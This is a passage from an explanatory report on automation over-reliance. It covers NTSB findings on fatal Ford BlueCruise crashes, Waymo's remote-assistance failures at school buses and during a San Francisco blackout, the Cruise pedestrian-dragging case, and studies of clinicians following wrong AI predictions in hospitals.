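In Philadelphia, alcohol alone could have caused the crash. Crashes involving a drunk driver killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023, and drunk drivers also hit stopped cars when no automation is in use. A blood test also found the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but nobody documented when the sample was taken, and frequent users can have the same level long after the effects wear off. The driver's speed cut her time to react by more than a third. The finding of over-reliance depends on her probable phone use and on a warning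 26 seconds before the crash that her eyes were off the road. Investigators could not interview her and did not know how much experience she had with BlueCruise.

### Ford's reply and the recommendations

*NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores) quotes Ford's response that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is largely compatible with the report. Investigators found no mechanical defects in either car, and the monitor and emergency brakes operated as Ford had designed them to, but investigators criticized the design. The one equipment failure was in a module in the San Antonio car that should have recorded the crash but saved nothing. This had no bearing on the collision.

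Ford also told CarPro that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents". That is true of the driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the only drunk driver was the man in the Honda, and the NTSB ruled out intoxication as a factor for the Ford driver. Shepardson reports a more accurate statement from Ford, that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

The board recommended that Ford build monitors that add up short glances away from the road, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers soon enough to limit how long they look away. It also recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and reduce how much speeding the system allows. Both recommendations apply only to new vehicles, so cars already on the road could keep the old monitor.

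The board also asked NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to require better monitors in all new cars with partial automation, and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing such systems. Other recommendations concern crash reports and recorded data. It also repeated a 2022 call for new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Congress had given regulators until November 2024 to require technology against impaired driving, but they missed the deadline.

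The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford and the two government bodies to reply within 90 days. Ford has said publicly that it will take the recommendations "under serious consideration". The European Union has moved faster, requiring distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026.

### A Tesla crash with a different cause

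A crash in Texas shows why investigators should not assume over-reliance whenever a driver had been using automation. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that a Tesla Model 3 left a road in Katy on June 19, 2026 and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the driver told police he had been using the car's self-driving software. The case drew national attention.

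Data from the car, however, showed that the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name is partial automation, but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* puts the speed at more than 113 km/h (70 mph) on a street with a limit of 48 km/h (30 mph). These findings are preliminary, and the pedal data cannot show why he pressed the accelerator.

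The Ford drivers' accounts were unreliable too. The man in San Antonio told Ford he had definitely been paying attention, and the woman in Philadelphia estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph. In all three crashes, investigators needed the car's data to correct what the driver had said.

The Texas finding covers only one crash. AP reports that NHTSA is also investigating the self-driving feature in 3.2 million Teslas after crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility.

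### Does partial automation make driving safer?

Three crashes cannot show whether partial automation prevents more accidents than it causes. That requires comparing crash rates, and manufacturers' crash reports to NHTSA are a poor basis for comparison because some companies learn of far more of their crashes than others do.

In 2024, the IIHS published a study of Nissan Rogues from the 2017 to 2019 model years and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. According to the NTSB, the study compared cars that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After the IIHS adjusted for differences such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. The IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

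Earlier research found that collision warnings and emergency braking do reduce crashes, and cars with partial automation usually have both. If a manufacturer compares such cars with older ones that have neither, it may attribute to partial automation a reduction in crashes that those two features caused.

The study covers only old systems from two manufacturers and does not include BlueCruise. It also did not show that partial automation makes crashes more common. Newer systems may detect hazards better, but drivers may also monitor them less closely. As Bainbridge's argument would predict, drivers in another study that the NTSB cites did considerably more things unrelated to driving while using a later system than an earlier one from the same manufacturer, because the later one could steer for longer without interruption.

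The IIHS surveyed owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while the system was driving. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. Those who were more comfortable with this also reported doing other things at the wheel more.

The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other manufacturers' systems. These ratings can help a buyer choose between systems, but they do not show that any system is safer than driving without one.

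One way to keep drivers attentive is to have them share the steering. Some systems yield easily to the driver's hands and let the car wander slightly within its lane. Drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect, so they rely on it less and stay more involved. Hands-free systems can't use this method because it works only while drivers' hands are on the wheel.

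## Driverless taxis: wrong answers, overloaded helpers and an unsafe stop

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. Its fallback, when the software fails or can't determine what to do, is to request help from people working remotely or to stop by itself. In Austin, a remote helper gave the wrong answer to a car run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In San Francisco, too many Waymo cars requested help at once during a blackout. In an earlier accident there, another company's car dragged an injured woman along the road while trying to pull over. Waymo's cars nevertheless crash less often than human drivers.

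### How a driverless taxi gets help

The industry calls these helpers' work remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that encounters traffic cones in an unusual arrangement and sends an agent a question about which lane they close. The agent sees live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video before answering. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a certain lane or propose a path. The agent does not steer the car, and the software keeps control while it waits for an answer and can reject the advice.

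Waymo explained in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey that its agents wait in a pool, answer one request, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. No agent watches a particular car, and the cars resolve most requests themselves before an answer arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. About half the agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

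If no helper answers, a Waymo car may find its own way through, or stop where it is if the software rates that as safest. If it loses its connection, it should look for a suitable place to pull over. When a stopped car can't continue, Waymo sends someone to drive it away. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks should also leave the road safely if nobody responds. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it offers fewer taxis when its helpers get too busy.

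*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to say how often people remotely help their cars. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it is a poor measure of performance, because its cars also ask for confirmation when they could proceed safely without it. The number would still help outsiders judge whether a company has enough helpers for an emergency.

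In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance. It visited one of the sites, examined training and daily operations, and confirmed that Waymo followed industry best practice. Waymo's summary of the audit does not mention any test of a citywide emergency or any measurement of how often agents answer wrongly.

### Austin: illegal passes and a recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. By December 2025, Austin's school district had reported 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars failing to stop, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). A student was still crossing the road in one of them, but nobody was hurt.

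NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after media reports of a similar case in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behavior to a software release of August 20, 2025. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With both in place, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and illegally drive on to clear the way.

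Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving safety, points out that this record is limited because the cars were running earlier versions of the software.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated the software in all its cars between November 5 and 17. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already been updated. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

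The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted six illegal passes since May. Any that happened before the release must have had another cause.

The problem continued after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet, but the whole fleet had it by early December, when another violation occurred, and there were two more incidents in January.

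The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses collect and drop off children. Waymo refused, according to *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025). One argument for refusing is that during a pause many passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often. But Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used tracking apps to avoid the buses, either of which would have kept the service running.

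### The wrong answer on January 12, 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January incidents, which had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and none hit anyone.

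The software update had addressed cars that moved off because they calculated they were in the way. In this case, the car stopped and asked for help, as Waymo intended, and the error came from the human helper who was supposed to prevent it.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the agent's answer. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture, or whether the agent lacked an American driver's license. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo says the typical delay from its American sites is about 0.15 seconds, and the bus had been stopped long enough for four vehicles to pass. The agents who hold only foreign licenses work in the Philippines, not Michigan. The agent may have had a poor camera view, looked too quickly, or been misled by the sight of other cars driving past.

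Markey's office also argued that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. In an example from Waymo's letter, an agent proposed a path, but the car waited because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to cross it. The car in Austin couldn't check the agent's answer in the same way, since it had requested help because its software couldn't interpret the signals with confidence. The ability to reject advice therefore protects mainly against collisions that a car can predict from its sensor data, and a car can still act on a wrong answer to a factual question.

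Waymo could require a second agent to confirm such an answer while the car stays put. This would catch some mistakes but also give the agents more requests to handle.

### The recall query and Waymo's reply

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

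Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. However, a car that passes a bus illegally gets a citation only if a camera or witness records the violation. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depended on witnesses. Schools also closed for the summer during the period Waymo cites. Eight months without a citation is encouraging for Austin, but it is weaker evidence for cities without such cameras.

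Whether the cars do better than human drivers at school buses is also disputed. Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that they did after the November update. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record had been perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The five human drivers who passed the bus on January 12 show that people break this law too, but a proper comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

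### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This mostly worked, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent a request to a human agent to confirm that they could go.

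Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, requests arrived faster than agents could answer them. Cars waiting for a reply stopped in intersections and traffic lanes and added to the congestion.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or overloads several safeguards, or many copies of a system, at once. On an ordinary day, cars need help with unrelated problems, such as confusing roadworks or a double-parked truck, so a small team can serve a large fleet. In the blackout, many cars requested help with the same problem at the same time. In 2024 Waymo had described a helpful human as "no more than a touch of a button away", but this was true only when few cars needed help at once.

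Waymo's critics blamed its management. Koopman told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars got into trouble. Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Before Waymo gave its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free the cars in a particular order.

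Waymo was not responsible for all the congestion. The police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised people to stay at home. But the cars did get in the way of emergency crews. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported on a city hearing held on March 2, 2026, where officials gave these details:

- More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. Waymo had only a little over 2,500 cars in all its cities at the time, so the count may include cars that stalled more than once.
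- People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two of them.
- At least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.
- In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city.

The city had been acting as part of Waymo's fallback without agreeing to. Officials at the hearing said removing disabled robotaxis was not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged this.

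Waymo apologized and said it was giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections with fewer requests for help. It said it had also trained its hotline staff further and begun sorting problems by urgency. The first change may do more in a large outage than adding a few agents. But Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had for each agent or when it would have more capacity. The figures it had published two weeks earlier imply one agent for about 43 cars.

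These changes did not prevent another jam. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show on July 4, 2026, and that some ran out of power. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis that waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, the same problem Smith had noticed in December. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Information about power outages would not have helped, because this jam had a different cause.

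Koopman worries more about an earthquake, which could block roads and cut off communications as well as power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he and Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, argue that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures.

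### Cruise: a stop that dragged a pedestrian

Two years before cars caused harm by standing still in the blackout, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, harmed a pedestrian by moving after a collision. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

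Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. It was programmed to respond by moving out of traffic, which usually makes sense because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. One camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

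The fallback relied on the same software that had just misclassified the collision. The car moved off without instructions from a remote agent, so the remote agents did not prevent the dragging either.

Cruise's dealings with regulators made matters worse. When its staff met regulators the day after the accident, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff played a video of the accident but did not point out the dragging, and in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the report, which is a reason for caution about that finding. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident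 to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. The company stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. According to Insurance Journal, the loss of the permit eventually led Cruise to cease operations.

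### A good average with repeated failures

Waymo's overall crash record is strong. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), the newest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a figure the company quotes in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026).

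Waymo's own researchers made that comparison, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Companies must report even minor contact to NHTSA, but people often do not report small crashes to the police, so the IIHS researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally have reported. Carrier Management (2026) gives the count as 64 in about 50 million driverless miles.

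The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's later and larger data show 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark. The IIHS data also end in December 2024, before the school-bus incidents and the blackout.

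Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which assumed no deaths and unchanged software.

The failures in Austin and San Francisco don't contradict these averages, partly because the averages count only crashes. They leave out a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or one that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, even if the delay harms the patient.

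Even if the school-bus fault had caused injuries, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes might have changed very little, because cars seldom meet a stopped school bus. Suppose that human drivers injure someone at a stopped bus once every 100 million miles and that Waymo's cars did so ten times as often. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars would have caused about 24 more such crashes than human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoided 841 injury crashes in total over the same distance. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80%, although children at bus stops would face ten times the risk from Waymo's cars that they face from human drivers.

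A reader of Koopman's article asked whether worse performance in a few rare situations is acceptable if far fewer people are hurt overall. It might be, if fixing the rare failures meant more people would be hurt overall. But Waymo can correct how its cars behave at school buses and still have fewer crashes at intersections. It is also more urgent to correct this fault than a human driver's, because every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

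Waymo's comparison also uses human crash rates on ordinary streets and leaves out freeways, where its cars have repeatedly entered construction zones. The company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over this in June 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). On November 5, three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on November 11 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

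## Hospital AI: clinicians who follow a wrong prediction

Most hospital AI gives advice, and a clinician decides what to do with it. A wrong prediction harms a patient only if the clinician acts on it or stops looking because of it. In experiments, nurses and doctors often follow wrong predictions, even doctors who have taken a course on the limits of AI. Outside tests have also found that some prediction models miss many of the patients who most need attention. Yet in a large Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI found more breast cancers than those without it.

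### Nurses and a misleading risk score

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, ran one of the largest experiments on how clinicians respond to AI errors. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about the patient, up to a maximum of 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The display then added one of four things:

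- no AI help
- a percentage, the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI notes that highlighted relevant data
- both the percentage and the notes

Participants did well if they were very concerned about the emergency patients and not very concerned about the others. The researchers measured the AI's effect as a percentage change from how well people told the two groups apart without it. Suppose that without AI, participants gave emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and the others an average of 3, a gap of four points. A 50% improvement would widen the gap to six points. A 100% decline would give both groups the same average. After a 120% decline, participants would be slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergency patients.

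Participants' judgement was 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The most misleading predictions therefore removed practically all of the participants' ability to recognise an emergency, although the participants could see the patient's data. The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so the nurses could in principle have corrected its predictions, but they followed them.

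Adding notes to the percentage made no significant difference, even though the highlighted data sometimes did not support the prediction and could have helped participants catch these errors. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo thought had overwhelmed any effect of the notes. Notes without a percentage had a similar but weaker effect, so they could also mislead.

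Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers do not think participants had stopped trying or knowingly left the decision to the AI. That points to automation bias more than complacency, so telling nurses to concentrate harder would probably not help much.

Most participants were undergraduates, and no real patient depended on their ratings. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how regular ward staff would respond.

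### The case for testing people and AI together

Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that testing an AI system by itself cannot show whether it is safe to use in a hospital. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), their two minimum requirements are that evaluators test people and AI together and that they include cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. They have used their own method, Joint Activity Testing, since 2020, mostly in studies with 20 to 30 participants. Every joint test revealed significant weaknesses in a system that had looked impressive by itself.

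They also object to judging a tool by its average effect. Suppose an AI tool improves judgement by 60% when it is right and makes it 108% worse when it is misleading, roughly the midpoints of their results. If it misleads in one case out of ten, judgement still improves by about 43% on average. A hospital that saw only that figure would buy the tool without learning that nurses could no longer recognise an emergency when the tool misled them. The average would stay positive until the tool misled people in more than a third of cases.

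Joint testing also makes rare failures easier to study, because testers can choose cases in which the AI is wrong and watch how people respond, rather than wait for it to make a mistake. These tests do not measure how often errors occur, so a hospital still needs to know the AI's error rate.

The main objection to joint tests, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they are slower and more expensive than automated ones and require expertise. A hospital might also have to repeat them after a software update. Existing rules do not require this much. The risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the European Union's AI Act both call for human oversight, but the researchers point out that neither examines how AI changes the overseer's judgement.

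### Doctors given wrong advice by a chatbot

Training in AI does not prevent these mistakes. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions as well as ordinary reference sources. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

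*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives results for 44 doctors, 22 in each group. Reviewers who did not know the doctors' groups scored their diagnostic reasoning, and the average was 84.9% in the error-free group and 73.3% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

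These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong suggestion. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if the other half were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted it.

However, the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Some doctors may have scored lower because they did not get the correct advice the other group received, and would have done no better alone. The trial therefore cannot show how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis because of an error in the advice.

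*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares how 46 doctors answered questions with and without a language model. The model raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the doctors also over-relied on it. When a doctor had been right without the model and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

Citations made the doctors easier to persuade, whether the model was right or wrong. When the model cited a source, doctors who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. Doctors resisted wrong answers 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. Citations are meant to let doctors check claims, but many of the doctors seem to have taken the presence of a citation as evidence that the claim was true. The cases with citations may have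 differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole gap.

### How much experience helps

Morey, Rayo and Woods write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. But the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, which suggests that experience gives partial protection.

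*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
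| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the correct next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when a language model's estimate of cancer risk was right, and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Experience helped more in this study, because wrong estimates made trainees early in their training much less accurate at classifying the images, while the accuracy of advanced trainees held steady.

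In all these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. The frequent errors might have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. If so, clinicians who have used a reliable tool for months could be even less prepared for a mistake than the participants were.

### Models that miss the sickest patients

The harm from following wrong predictions depends on how often hospital AI is wrong and about which patients. In the United States, the best-known case is a model from the records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis,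 even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Distribution shift may explain part of the gap, because Epic developed the model on patients from other health systems. The two evaluations also defined sepsis differently.

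Epic has since released a second version, which hundreds of American hospitals now use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays across four health systems. It also found large differences between institutions and many false alerts, and advised each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

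Even the better score may overstate the model's accuracy. Epic's software produces many predictions during a patient's stay, but evaluations usually count only the highest one before sepsis begins, so a model can get credit for a single high score among many low ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results by patient and by individual prediction for 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction, and the share of warnings that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%.

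Nurses see individual predictions, so the lower figures better reflect what using the model is like. Staff who get 24 false warnings for every real one will probably start ignoring the warnings. They could still over-rely on the model by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that a patient is well.

*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The researchers, led by a team at Virginia Tech, started with real patients who had survived and whose readings were normal, then changed one or more vital signs to dangerous values. The models should have predicted a much higher risk of death, but they missed 66% of the dangerous conditions in these invented cases.

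The results for three of the models show how differently they failed:

| Model | Dangerous cases recognised, one abnormal vital sign | Dangerous cases recognised, several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| Standard neural network | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Neural network that first processes each vital sign separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

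The simple model's risk estimate could only rise or only fall as a vital sign increased, so if it treated low blood pressure as dangerous, it had to treat high blood pressure as safe. When the researchers raised six vital signs to dangerous levels together, its estimated risk of death fell in every case. The neural networks could in principle learn that both extremes are dangerous, but mostly had not. A transformer, a newer type of network, responded better but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures.

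Ordinary testing would not have exposed these faults. Developers usually set aside 10% to 15% of their patient data for testing, and those patients resemble the ones used for training. Few of them have extreme readings, and only 13.2% of the patients in the main dataset died. Pias and colleagues calculated that their cases with several abnormal signs were almost three times as far from the training data as the usual test set. Giving the deaths more weight in training helped little.

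The researchers trained the models themselves on public datasets, so the 66% figure does not describe products used in hospitals. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 invented cases, and the researchers labelled the rest using published normal ranges. Some of the invented cases are also unlikely, such as one extreme reading in an otherwise healthy patient.

A model that predicts death can also learn from hospital records that alarming readings are not very dangerous, because staff treat patients with such readings at once and they often survive as a result. Its low estimate may then be accurate for patients who get treatment, but if a nurse takes it to mean that a patient can wait, the patient could die.

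### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only if they keep their own skills. The main evidence that they may not is a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors' rate of detecting adenomas without AI fell by six percentage points after they began using it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the study compared 795 examinations before the change with 648 afterwards, and that the true fall probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

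Critics have offered other explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, or make clear whether the later patients who had examinations without AI were randomly assigned to them.

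The patients also differed between the two periods, but not all of the differences support the critics. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

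*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

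The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were using AI on some patients while examining others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. One possible cause is a habit seen in an earlier experiment, in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking growths. Doctors could lose that habit once they stop using AI.

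The Norwegian result does not rule out a smaller loss among experienced doctors, since their odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by up to about a quarter. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it much.

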